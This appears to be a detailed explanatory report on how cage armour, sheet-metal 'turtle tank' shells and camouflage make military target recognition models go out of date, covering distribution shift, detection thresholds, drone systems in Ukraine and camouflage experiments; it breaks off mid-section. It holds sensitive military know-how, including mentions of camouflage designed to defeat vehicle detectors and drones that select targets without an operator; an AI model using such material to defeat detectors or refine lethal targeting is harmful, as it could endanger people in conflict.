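# How changes in enemy equipment and tactics make military target recognition models go out of date

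## How recognition models learn targets and why they go stale

A target recognition model is software trained on labelled examples to find and name military objects in images, radar returns or sound. Armies use these models to search hours of drone video for tanks and, increasingly, to pick out vehicles through an attack drone's camera. Each model depends on signatures, which are the ways objects appear to a sensor through their shape, colour, heat, radar return, sound and motion. Signatures change during a long war as crews weld bars and mesh over their hulls, units that lose their armoured carriers drive vans instead, and workshops repaint the vehicles they repair. The model stays the same, so its accuracy can fall even if nobody has tried to fool it.

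### From labelled images to a flag on the screen

Training begins when an annotator draws a rectangle around each vehicle in a frame of video and attaches a class name such as "tank" or "truck". In *Smart weapons*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its annotated collection contains 5 million frames from the battlefield. Volunteers and private companies helped with the labelling, under written rules on matters such as resolution and season, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

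The developer then runs the images through the model in small batches. For each batch, the model outputs boxes and names, a formula measures how much they differ from the annotator's, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports training a detector for camouflaged vehicles with batches of 16 and 300 passes through the whole training set. The researchers kept the version that did best on a validation set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training and used to test the model.

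A validation set goes out of date just as the training images do. If both come from last year's footage, the test score stays high while performance at the front drops. CSIS reports that the Avengers team, which builds recognition software for Ukraine's Defence Ministry, has a validation set that includes tanks in different colours, tanks hidden in bushes and tanks under anti-drone nets. This is a partial remedy, because it covers only variations that have already been photographed.

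For each object it finds, a trained detector outputs a box, a class name and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The system flags the object only if its score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a tank in a field scores 0.62, so a box appears on the operator's screen. The crew then hangs netting over the hull, and the same tank at the same distance scores 0.41. The box no longer appears, and the operator can't see that the score was close to the threshold. This is a miss, a real target that the model fails to flag or names wrongly. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would flag the tank again, along with any wrecks and farm machinery that also score above 0.4. Objects like these, which the model flags as targets but which aren't, are called false alarms.

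Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between missed targets and false alarms. Engineers measure this trade-off with two ratios. Recall is the share of real targets that the model flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real targets. Plotting precision against recall as the threshold changes gives a curve for each class, and the area under it is that class's average precision. The mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the mean average precision (mAP), the usual headline score for a detector.

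The score also depends on where the model draws its box. A detection counts only if the box overlaps the annotator's by some minimum, often half of the area that the two cover together. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) took detectors trained on civilian pictures and tested them on newly recorded footage of T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles and other military and civilian traffic. In some frames a model found the tank but drew its box around the hull and left out the gun barrel, which is unsurprising because its training pictures contained no tanks. This lowered the score, though the missing barrel would matter little to a soldier. mAP can therefore fall even when a model finds just as many tanks.

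Even allowing for that, the results were poor. The best detector scored 29.3, though the only classes were "person" and "vehicle". Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs raised one model's score on aerial frames from 17.5 to 27.1, but lowered its score on ground-level frames from 26.9 to 18.9. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their figures also show a risk in updating a model hastily, since adjusting it towards one sort of picture can make it less accurate on another.

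### Why a change of paint can matter

A recognition model learns whatever cues separate the classes in its training images. If most of the tanks in those images are green, have a white letter on the side and stand in mud, the model can use the paint, the letter and the mud to recognize tanks, as well as the outline of the turret and gun. The training procedure doesn't distinguish essential features, such as the turret, from incidental ones, such as the mud. Developers may not find out which cues a model uses until a vehicle appears without one of them.

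Research on everyday objects suggests that image models rely more on texture and people more on shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), image networks identified objects from texture cues 63 per cent of the time and from shape cues 46 per cent of the time, while people agreed almost perfectly on the shapes. When the two cues conflict, as in a picture of an aeroplane covered in elephant skin, children aged four to six go by shape in 88 per cent of their decisions, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025). Standard image models in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also leaned towards texture, but models trained with the help of language moved towards shape.

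The finding is disputed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects it, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) shows a flaw in the usual test. Removing the texture from the image backgrounds raised the shape scores across a set of 86 networks, even though the networks themselves had not changed. This work was not about tanks, but it makes it plausible that new paint or a camouflage net reduces a model's accuracy more than a human observer's. Measuring the difference requires tests on military vehicles, such as the comparison of bare and camouflaged ones in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026).

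People also use background knowledge to recognize targets. A soldier who sees a metal shed driving across a field, with tracks underneath and a gun barrel in front, concludes that there is a tank inside because the soldier knows what parts a tank has and why its crew might want a roof. A detector has only the patterns it learned from its training images. However, CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage confuse both operators and algorithms, and that software can pick up distinctions that tired observers miss.

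Radar models have a similar problem. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes, which depend on the angles of the target's metal surfaces. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) therefore lists changes of pose, moving parts and altered geometry among the conditions a radar recognition system has to handle.

### Four changes and the errors they cause

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Signature drift is distribution shift that builds up over time because the enemy's equipment or behaviour changes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, classify distribution shifts by whether the inputs, the labels, or the relationship between them has changed. Applying their scheme to a battlefield gives four cases.

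In the simplest case, a known vehicle looks different. For example, a T-72 crew fits cage armour, which is bars, mesh or netting fixed around a vehicle to stop drones or set them off before they reach the hull. The picture has changed, but the correct label is still T-72. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the correct label for any given input, p(y|x), does not. This shift tends to cause misses, because the model's score falls below the threshold or the model classifies the tank as a truck. The civilian equivalent in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) is a car with a large bullbar or a trailer of a kind rare in the training set.

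A new kind of vehicle is a harder case. If the enemy fields a self-propelled gun that did not exist when annotators labelled the training data, the model has no class for it. The model may output nothing, or it may give the gun the closest label it has, perhaps "tank". That is still a miss by the definition above, but the operator at least sees a box around the vehicle. The gun may also be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A detector needs a separate mechanism to recognise such unfamiliar inputs.

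The mix of vehicles can also change while each type looks the same as before. This is label shift, in which the frequency of each class, p(y), changes but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. Suppose a model flags 90 of every 100 tanks and wrongly flags 2 of every 100 other vehicles. On a road with 100 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, it produces 90 correct flags and 18 false ones, so five in six flags are right. If the enemy then pulls back most of the tanks, leaving 10 among 1,000 vehicles, the model produces 9 correct flags and about 20 false ones. Fewer than one flag in three is now right, even though the model's error rates have not changed. An operator who still trusts the flags as much as before risks approving a strike on a vehicle that is not a tank.

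Finally, the correct label for an object can change because its use has changed, even if it looks the same. This is called concept shift. The distribution of images, p(x), stays the same, but the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x), changes. For example, if delivery vans start carrying ammunition, a model that labels one as a civilian van describes the image correctly but misses a target. If the developers then add vans to the list of targets, any civilian van could cause a false alarm. Sharper images will not distinguish the two kinds of van when they differ only in their cargo.

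Real events mix these cases, and some start with a change of sensor. In early 2022 the Avengers team trained its models on footage from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads. Russian forces then left northern Ukraine, and in most areas their vehicles stopped driving freely past cameras. The team had to switch to drone footage, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes. CSIS reports that the roadside models became less useful, which could happen even if the Russian vehicles looked the same.

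A model's confidence scores may not reveal that it has gone out of date. Engineers sometimes estimate accuracy in the field by averaging these scores, which saves labelling new data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analysed this method for radar detectors and found that it tends to overestimate real performance under distribution shift. The result concerns radar, but it is a good reason for units with camera models to label some fresh footage and check the models' accuracy on it.

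### Protection, concealment and deception of the model

Armies alter their equipment for three reasons, and it is seldom clear from a photograph which one applies. The first is protection or convenience, as when a crew fits a cage to stop drones or a unit uses a van because that is what it could get. The second is to hide from any observer, human or machine, by using branches or netting or by moving at night. Neither reason requires any knowledge of the enemy's software. Crews would make these changes even if no army used recognition models, so any damage to a model is a side effect.

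The third motive is to defeat the model itself, for instance with stripes on a truck that are meant to make a detector fail. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses image editing to design vehicle camouflage that is meant to defeat detectors while blending into the surroundings.

How long a retrained model stays useful depends on why the enemy changed a target's appearance, even though the motive makes no difference to the image. A tank crew keeps its cage for as long as drones keep coming, so a model retrained on caged tanks stays useful until the cage design changes. An opponent who uses a pattern to fool the model has a reason to change it as soon as it stops working. Fast retraining matters in both cases, but more in the second.

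### What the models do in Ukraine and where a person decides

Ukrainian forces use recognition software mainly to sort reconnaissance video. Drone feeds go into Vezha, the streaming part of the army's Delta battlefield system. According to a CSIS account covering the period up to early 2025, software ranked the streams by activity, so that a feed of empty fields dropped down the list, and people still did most of the classifying and logging. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine now says that its software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment shown in the streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry gives no false alarm rate and no separate detection rate for vehicles with cages or nets.

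Other models suggest targets to a drone pilot. ZIR, a small module, uses a model trained on openly available data, with classes that range from infantry and civilian cars to artillery and tanks. CSIS reports that it finds and locks on to targets from a kilometre away. Signature drift directly affects this kind of system, because the pilot may never notice a vehicle that the model does not flag.

The third use is holding a lock in the last stretch of flight, where jamming is often worst. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* describes software that puts a "lock box" on the target and takes over for the final 500 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving, a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock, and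 the pilot let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the car. The head of the test team told NPR that humans select the target. The Defence Ministry also says that an operator makes the final decision on the target and the attack when its forces strike with any of their more than 70 AI systems.

Holding a lock on a target is a different task from recognizing it. A basic tracker stores the patch of image inside the box at the moment of lock, then searches each new frame for the region most like that patch. If the tank had a sheet-metal shell when the pilot chose it, the stored patch includes the shell, and the tracker can follow the tank without classifying it as one. Because the tracker depends less on class names than a model that searches for targets by itself, it is less affected when vehicles change from month to month.

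Trackers can also fail. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last minute into a pile of debris. In practice, tracking and recognition also overlap. In The Fourth Law's system, as CSIS describes it, one algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. That network could plausibly make errors when the outline is unlike those in its training data.

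Some drones reportedly search for targets on their own. The Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian specialist's observations from May 2025 of a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets and reportedly needs no operator to authorise the strike. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia processor and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of another Russian drone. *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (Lrytas, 2026), a Lithuanian article that draws on *New Scientist*, reports that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones have killed soldiers in what the manufacturer called a test that never led to regular use. The class name and the threshold determine what such a drone attacks. If the model is out of date, the drone may fly past a tank it fails to recognise, or strike something it mistakes for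 a target without any operator having the chance to stop it.

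## Cages, nets and sheet-metal shells on tanks

Between 2021 and 2024, Russian crews went from fixing a metal grille above the turret to enclosing the entire tank in sheet steel. Ukrainian crews also added cages. Crews on both sides did this to survive drones and missiles, not to fool recognition software.

### Roof screens and cages, 2021 to early 2024

The first photographs of screens above Russian turrets date from July 2021, according to Defense Mirror's *New Top Attack Protection for Russian Tanks Revealed at Army 2023* (2023). That November, The War Zone's *Russian T-80 Tank With Improvised Anti-Drone Armor Reportedly Appears In Crimea* linked them to the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijani drones had destroyed Armenian armour from above. Ukraine also had one of the drones used there, the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2. A grille might set off a falling munition before it hit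 the thin turret roof, and make the Javelin, an American missile that dives on to a tank, less effective. The screens had no standard pattern, and crews had left some of the metal unpainted. Janes (2022) described a single flat screen on the tanks of one airborne division and a sturdier cage with a tapered front on others.

From directly overhead, a tank without a screen looks like a long rectangle with a rounded turret in the middle and a gun barrel sticking out. A screen adds a second rectangle that covers the turret and hides its hatches, but the barrel, the hull edges and the warm engine deck at the back stay visible. From the side, the screen hides almost nothing, but it adds a raised line on posts and makes the tank taller. Models may differ in how much they rely on each of these cues.

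Crews then fitted screens to other vehicles and made the screens heavier. A rocket launcher had one by April 2023, as The War Zone's *‘Cope Cages’ Go Mainstream At Russia’s Arms Bazaar* shows. The War Zone's *Russian Tank With ‘Cope Cage’ Covered In Explosive Reactive Armor Emerges* describes a T-72B3 that appeared in May with reactive armour, bricks that explode outwards when a warhead hits them, on its roof screen. The bricks make the see-through grille look solid from above.

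A roof screen does little against a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone that a pilot steers through its own camera. The drone can fly under the screen at a shallow angle and into an open hatch, so crews extended the cages down the sides. In August 2023 exhibitors at a Russian arms fair showed T-80 and T-90 tanks with two steel plates on top of the cage and mesh around it. Savage reported in *Ukraine conflict* that on 14 January 2024 Russia's Defence Ministry posted a video of a T-80BVM whose roof cage carried a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

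Side mesh breaks up the turret outline and the line where the turret meets the hull. The mesh's effect on the image depends on distance. Suppose a drone camera has a frame 1,920 pixels wide and a 20-degree field of view. At one kilometre, the frame covers about 350 metres of ground from side to side, so each pixel covers 18 centimetres and a seven-metre hull is 38 pixels long. A mesh bar one or two centimetres thick is too thin to show up separately, so it blends with whatever is behind it, and the turret looks smudged but may still be recognisable. A solid steel sheet hides the turret at any distance.

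Many crews also drape camouflage nets over the cage, which break up the edges and replace the paint's colour with their own. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* used mostly close-up pictures, in which camouflaged vehicles generally stayed visible and telling similar types apart was the harder task.

### Turtle tanks

A turtle tank is a tank covered almost entirely by an improvised sheet-metal shell. A Ukrainian drone video posted on 8 April 2024 shows the first known example leading an attack near Krasnohorivka in the Donetsk region. The Armourer's Bench, a military equipment website that logged these vehicles week by week, identified it as a T-72 with a mine plough, which has blades that push mines aside. The shell had a white panel at the front that could have come from a van's roof.

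Drones were again the reason for the added protection. According to Jakub Janovsky, an analyst who tracks equipment losses, American aid to Ukraine was late in 2024, so Ukrainian units used far more FPV drones instead, and Russian losses rose (summarised in Levin, 2026, *Turtle Tanks Lost The War*). A shell makes a warhead explode on the outer sheet, some distance from the hull, which weakens its effect on the tank. It often took 10 to 15 drones to immobilise a turtle tank and 30 to 50 to destroy it. That is two to five times the number for an ordinary tank, according to *Turtle Tanks Are An Evolutionary Dead End* (Axe, 2026), which also draws on Janovsky.

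This shell hid far more cues than any cage had. The War Zone's *Bizarre ‘Turtle Tank’ Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely* describes a crude, shed-like trapezoidal structure. From above, a metal roof hides the turret, hatches, engine deck and most of the hull edges. From the side, flat walls hide the turret and upper hull, but the lower part of the tracks and the plough remain visible. The barrel may show at the open front, but on some later vehicles no main gun is visible.

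How the shells affect a tank's heat signature is less certain. Solid metal blocks a thermal camera's direct view of the engine deck, but the hot exhaust still has to escape and the sheets themselves warm up. Thermal footage that a Ukrainian brigade shared on 2 May 2024 showed the outline of a shell but not how it was built. The shell of a turtle tank that Ukraine captured in June had a gap above the engine. Thermal cameras can probably still detect a covered tank, but as a different shape from a bare one.

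A second turtle tank, filmed around 15 April, had a closed shell of corrugated metal and a jammer on the roof. Its turret could not turn. Army Recognition's *New Russian Turtle Tank Equipped with Jamming System Spotted in Ukraine* (2024) said it was nearly impossible to tell which tank was underneath, and assumed it was a T-72 because that is the most common Russian type.

Variants followed quickly. By 25 April an infantry fighting vehicle had a shell, and one tank had a camouflage net over red corrugated sheets. Another tank, reportedly from the Chasiv Yar area further north, had a painted camouflage pattern and chain curtains. On 5 May a tank appeared with wire cages covering the outside of its shell and a mine roller, a set of heavy wheels mounted in front to detonate mines before the tracks reach them. The cages make the shell's flat walls uneven, and the roller adds a large object that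 most tanks don't have.

In *Ode to the Turtle Tank* (2024), the retired Australian general Mick Ryan sorts these vehicles into generations: cages and camouflage, then a shell, then a shell with jammers, then a shell with jammers, extra cages and a mine roller. The order is roughly right, but some vehicles don't fit it. The first tank with a shell already had a plough. In early May, two T-62s carried jammers and ploughs under a mixture of chain-link and gratings. The tank that Ukraine captured on 17 June, six weeks after the supposedly newer type appeared, had jammers but no mine-clearing equipment. One wrecked T-62 had an old roof cage inside its shell. A developer who replaces last month's training images with this month's would therefore make the model worse at recognising vehicles that are still in use.

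Crews kept adding layers. Kyiv Post describes a video, posted on 21 August 2024, of a T-80 with a box of eight-millimetre steel built over its existing cage. Around the end of 2025, some Russian vehicles began to carry clusters of branching glass-fibre rods that hold drones away from the hull. By May 2026, Axe was listing rubber mats, hanging chains and metal quills among the latest additions. Quills and rods add an irregular outline around the straight edges that make a shell easy to describe.

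| Form | Earliest dated image | Time since the form above |
|---|---|---|
| Roof screen | July 2021 | – |
| Roof screen with reactive armour | May 2023 | 22 months |
| Cage with steel plates and surrounding mesh | August 2023 | 3 months |
| Roof cage with jammer | 14 January 2024 | 5 months |
| Sheet-metal shell | 8 April 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Shell with jammer | about 15 April 2024 | 1 week |
| Shell with outer cages and mine roller | 5 May 2024 | 3 weeks |
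| Steel box over an existing cage | 21 August 2024 | 15 weeks |
| Glass-fibre rods | November 2025 to January 2026 | 15 months or more |

These are dates of filming or publication, so each form is somewhat older than its date. The first shell appeared almost three years after the first roof screen, but three kinds of shell then appeared within 27 days. The Telegraph's *The truth about Russia’s turtle tanks* warned in June 2024 that a new version might be ready before Ukraine had finished examining the captured one.

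Changes that matter to an engineer looking for weak spots may have little effect on a recognition model. A jammer matters to a drone pilot, but it takes up only a few pixels on the roof and may change the model's output very little. Replacing the turret with a shed roof is a much larger change. The dates of these changes show how often builders altered the vehicle, but some of the alterations would give a developer no reason to retrain the model.

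### How many tanks carried them

Published accounts give impressions of the numbers but no counts. Cages were common on both sides by April 2024, according to The War Zone. Turtle tanks were much rarer. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian 'tank-turtle' destroyed by drones* (2026) quotes the weapons expert Ivan Kyrychevskyi, who says that Russia has a limited number of them and usually puts them at the head of an armoured column. They can still make up a high proportion of the vehicles in a single attack. A video from May 2024 shows three vehicles with shells and one tank without. The Armourer's Bench cautions that its images capture only a fraction of what happens at the front. The images are probably also unrepresentative, because people are more likely to share a video of a strange vehicle than of an ordinary one.

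Missing a small number of turtle tanks can do more harm than a model's overall score suggests. Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of ordinary tanks but no turtle tanks. If 50 of every 1,000 tanks are turtle tanks, the model still finds 855, and its recall falls only from 90 to 85.5 per cent. A developer might attribute this drop to bad weather. However, the 50 turtle tanks it misses lead assaults and clear minefields for the forces behind them.

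Their builders also follow no common design. Kyrychevskyi says tank crews assemble them in the field from whatever materials they have. The captured shell combined rusty bare metal, old paint in several colours, wire fencing and rubber matting. If image models rely heavily on texture, which researchers dispute, each turtle tank could present them with a rather different texture.

### Telling friend from foe

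Russia and Ukraine both fight with Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72 and T-80, so observers have to tell them apart by smaller features, including the arrangement of reactive armour, the equipment on the turret, the paint and the markings. Both armies use cages, and the mesh and steel cover many of these features. A model needs those details if it has separate classes for Russian and Ukrainian tanks, rather than a single "tank" class that doesn't distinguish the two sides.

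A model may also learn to treat the shell itself as evidence that a tank is Russian if every shell in its training images is on a Russian vehicle. After Ukrainian forces captured a turtle tank in June 2024, soldiers drove it to the rear with their brigade's flag on top. Its panels still carried Russian slogans, including "Hero-Z". The tank looked nearly the same as it had the day before, but its correct label had changed from enemy to friendly, an example of concept shift. Vehicles also change hands in the other direction. A Russian military blogger described one vehicle fitted with a shell, nicknamed the Scorpion, as a captured tank without its turret.

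The capture is weaker evidence of confusion than it first appears. According to The Armourer's Bench, the crew got lost, saw a Ukrainian M113 troop carrier and followed it, and a man said to be the driver climbed out to ask the way. But the M113 is an American design that looks nothing like a Russian tank, and the account doesn't mention a cage on it. In another version, the crew was disoriented after a drone attack. The driver of a turtle tank can see very little to either side, so the shell may have kept the Russians from seeing out properly, which is a different problem from disguising a vehicle.

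Markings are of limited help. Russia's 40th Naval Infantry Brigade painted a large white V on the sides of its turtle tank and rings in the colours of the Russian flag around the barrel. A person or a model can recognise the V from the side at moderate range, but it isn't visible from directly overhead. At 18 centimetres per pixel, a letter one metre high is five or six pixels tall. Mud and netting cover paint, and an enemy can copy a letter in minutes. A missing marking is also weak evidence, since many vehicles never had one.

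Identification marks are more dependable when the same army controls both the marks and the software that reads them. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 an observer saw a Russian swarm of six drones with wings in different colours, so that the drones could recognise one another. For ground vehicles, location is usually a better guide than appearance. The institute also describes Mission Control, an application in Ukraine's Delta system that drone operators use to plan missions and avoid friendly fire. Such information can prevent a strike on a friendly tank even when the camera image doesn't show which side the tank belongs to.

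### The Panzer IV and the Tiger in 1944

People have also struggled to recognise tanks with added plates. From 1943 Germany hung thin steel skirts on frames around the hulls and turrets of its Panzer IV tanks. Like the cages in Ukraine, the skirts were meant as protection. Panzerworld's *Erroneous Equipment Names*, citing notes of a February 1943 conference with Hitler, says they were meant to stop fire from Soviet anti-tank rifles. American intelligence believed they were meant to set off shells early.

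Armor skirts changed the look of German tanks. *Armor Skirting on German Tanks* (1943), an article in the American military intelligence magazine Tactical and Technical Trends, warned troops that skirts would make identification harder except at short range. The magazine later added that extensive skirting hid almost all the features most important for identification. The plates around the turret gave the Panzer IV a bulkier, squarer outline, closer to that of the much more dangerous Tiger.

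There is good evidence that crews reported too many Tigers. *Anglo-American Responses to German War Technology in World War II* (East, 2020) cites a British 30 Corps intelligence summary on German losses between 6 and 26 June 1944. British tank crews had reported destroying nearly twice as many Tigers as Panzer IVs, although the officer who wrote the summary knew that there were far more Panzer IVs in the area. In an invented example, if crews had destroyed 50 Panzer IVs and 10 Tigers but reported 20 and 40, they would have misreported at least 30 of the 50 Panzer IVs as Tigers.

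The summary suggests that the Germans were camouflaging Panzer IVs to look like Tigers. East had not come across this practice and offers the skirts as a possible explanation, but gives at least as much weight to the Tiger's reputation. Crews expected to meet Tigers everywhere. "Everything looked like a Tiger in those days", one British officer recalled. Newspapers made the same mistake under much less pressure. The Canadian army's *The Maple Leaf* misidentified a Panzer IV as a Tiger in March 1944, and the American *Stars and Stripes* did the same with a Panther that July. Skirts on a Panzer IV cannot explain the second error, because the Panther has its own distinctive shape.

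We therefore know from the 1944 reports that people named the wrong tank, but not how much of the error came from the skirts. Training data can affect a model roughly as expectation affects people. A model trained mostly on T-72s will tend to label a tank "T-72" when a shell hides the evidence, much as Army Recognition assumed that the most common tank was underneath. The guess may often be right, but it relies on which tank is common, so it becomes less reliable when the enemy brings older T-62s out of storage.

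### From a changed appearance to a failed model

A model trained before 2024 may still recognize a turtle tank. It will miss the tank only if the shell hides a cue that would have been visible at the drone's search distance, the model depended on that cue, and no other cue, such as the tracks or the dust behind them, makes up for the loss. The confidence score must also fall below the threshold, or a different class must score highest. Even then, someone watching the video may notice the mistake.

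Evidence from human observers supports only the claim that shells make a vehicle's type harder to identify. People who could not tell what was under a shell could still see that it was an armoured vehicle, and Ukrainian pilots struck many of them. When FPV drones hit the Scorpion in May 2024, the Ukrainian open-source group Cyber Boroshno suggested that it was an unusual MT-LB, a light tracked carrier, while The Armourer's Bench thought it was probably a T-62M without its gun. RBC-Ukraine's article states that the additions distort a tank's appearance, although its English text also says that the exact type is "not difficult" to identify, which may be a translation error. If a model has the same trouble as these observers, shells would reduce the performance of a system that flags any armoured vehicle only slightly, but would have a larger effect on one that searches only for tanks or chooses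 a weapon by vehicle type.

The closest thing to a filmed failure is the late January 2024 clip of the Lancet-3 that swerved into debris. The operator's screen shows roughly how the Lancet locks onto a target. In an October 2023 strike described in Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, the operator held a rocket launcher inside a large square frame. A green border then appeared with a message that the drone had acquired the target, and the crosshair stayed on the launcher until impact.

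In January the lock evidently did not hold, but the footage can't show why. The institute's account does not mention a cage, a net or any other modification on the vehicle. The strike came about ten weeks before the first turtle tank appeared, and that tank was Russian, whereas the Lancet was targeting Ukrainian vehicles. Many Ukrainian vehicles did have cages by then, so a cage is a possible cause. The tracker could also have shifted from the dark vehicle to a dark heap beside it as the picture grew larger and shook in the final seconds.

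Even the role of the software is unclear. According to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, video alone can't show whether the software that drew the box on the screen was steering the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator. The journalist David Hambling noticed in February 2024 that the box and the "target locked" message had disappeared from about two weeks of new Lancet videos, and concluded that the manufacturer had withdrawn the feature because it was not ready. Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense found this plausible, though one doubted that it could be independently confirmed. If Hambling was right, the feature had general faults, so there is less reason to blame the appearance of one vehicle.

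The institute reports that a Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that homing drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both problems can occur without a cage, so to show that a cage caused a failure, someone would have to fly the same drone at the same vehicle many times, with and without the cage, at matching angles and in similar light.

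Later Lancet drones may be more vulnerable to changes in a vehicle's appearance. SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI* describes a version that displays the vehicle's name on the screen, which used to show only that the drone had locked on. This suggests that the drone now uses a recognition model, and a cage could cause such a model to misidentify the vehicle even when a simple tracker would have stayed locked on.

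### Why a shell may be easier to find

Turtle tanks arguably help the people hunting them. Army Recognition notes that their visibility made them targets. Ukrainian drones followed the first one back to its base, where artillery apparently destroyed it. Footage of the wreckage appeared on 9 April, one day after the video that made the tank famous. Turtle tanks are slower and bigger than ordinary tanks, have long straight edges and often push a plough or roller. *War Is Crazy* (2026), from the partisan American outlet PJ Media, describes a giant version in March 2026 with jammers, mine rollers and a rear extension for infantry. It reportedly moves at 6 miles per hour on roads, against about 37 for an ordinary T-72. A model that compares successive frames could use that low speed as a cue.

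All this helps only after retraining, and much of the footage available for that shows the same few vehicles. Ukraine's 93rd Brigade posted new FPV video on 18 May 2024 of a turtle tank already filmed on 14 May, and a tank first seen on 8 May reappeared in another brigade's video ten days later. Training on hundreds of frames of one tank teaches a model only about that tank. If a developer splits those frames at random between the training and validation sets, the model is tested on a vehicle it has already seen and can score well even if it can't find a new one. Developers can avoid this by keeping all images of a vehicle in the same set.

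Retraining can also increase false alarms. Soldiers on both sides call these vehicles sheds, and a PJ Media writer thought the giant one looked like a food truck. A model that has learned to flag corrugated boxes may also flag real sheds and box-bodied lorries, some of them civilian. A tank's tracks and plough would help to distinguish it when the camera can see below the edge of the shell, and so would its movement when it is driving. Developers would need to add many images of ordinary sheds and lorries to the training data, labelled as things to ignore.

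The effort would have been useful for longer than many expected. In June 2024 Ryan called the turtle tank a temporary solution and predicted that its opportunity would end soon. In January 2026 Kyrychevskyi still described turtle tanks at the head of Russian columns, and the giant version appeared two months later. The details had changed a great deal by then, but a model trained in summer 2024 to detect a large metal box on tracks would still have had targets to detect.

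## Experiments on camouflaged vehicles and altered T-72 tanks

Photographs from Ukraine show how tanks changed, but not how much any model's accuracy fell as a result. Controlled tests can measure that drop, although the ones described here did not include cage armour. A Dutch team tested a camera-based recognition model on vehicles under branches, nets and fitted covers. In the 1990s, American researchers began testing radar classifiers on T-72s whose fittings differed from those of the tank in the training data.

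### Branches, nets and fitted covers

The camera test comes from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a September 2026 paper by Isabel Stein and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University. They trained a detector, GroundingDINO, on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. GroundingDINO had already been trained on large general image collections, so it only had to learn the military classes from these photographs. The team then tested it on 303 photographs of real camouflaged vehicles from the web.

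The researchers could find camouflaged examples of only seven classes: the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks, the PzH 2000 and M109 self-propelled howitzers, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle and the Fennek wheeled scout car. Foliage covered the vehicles in 93 of the photographs and netting in 141. The other 69 showed multi-spectral covers, which are fitted materials meant to hide a vehicle from heat sensors as well as ordinary cameras. For comparison, they used 190 photographs of the same seven classes without camouflage.

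The detector scored 86.6 mAP on the uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. Foliage gave the lowest score, 54.1, followed by netting at 60.4 and multi-spectral covers at 75.4. (The three scores don't average to 56.8 because the precision and recall curves are calculated afresh for each set of pictures.)

The hard part with these close-ups is naming the vehicle type, so a drop of 30 points does not mean that the detector overlooked 30 per cent of the vehicles. Six of the seven classes have a hull, tracks, a turret and a barrel, and a detector that calls a PzH 2000 an M109 loses points even though both are howitzers that an army would want to hit. Some of the lost points may also come from badly placed boxes, because a net that hangs past the hull hides the vehicle's edges and the score averages over overlap requirements from 50 to 95 per cent.

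Stein and colleagues attribute the order of the scores to how each cover changes the vehicle's outline. A detector needs details such as turret corners, barrel length and wheel spacing to tell one tracked howitzer from another. Branches and nets hide some of these details and add edges that aren't part of the vehicle. A fitted cover changes the surface colour and texture but mostly follows the shape underneath, so the turret is still recognisable.

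If that is right, this detector relied on shape more than the research on texture bias would suggest. A model that went mainly by texture should have done worst on the covers that replaced the whole surface, but this detector did best on them. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the team found multi-spectral covers on only four classes, the Fennek, M1A2, CV90 and Leopard 2. Those classes may have been easier to tell apart from the start, since they include the one wheeled vehicle and no pair of similar howitzers. A fair comparison would need the scores for bare, leafy and netted vehicles of those four classes alone, which the paper doesn't give. Multi-spectral covers also hide part of the wheels and barrel in many pictures, so they don't change texture alone.

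### Adding camouflage to the training pictures

The obvious remedy is to train on camouflaged vehicles, but photographs of them are scarce. So the team added camouflage to the photographs they already had, using image-editing models that alter a picture according to a written instruction.

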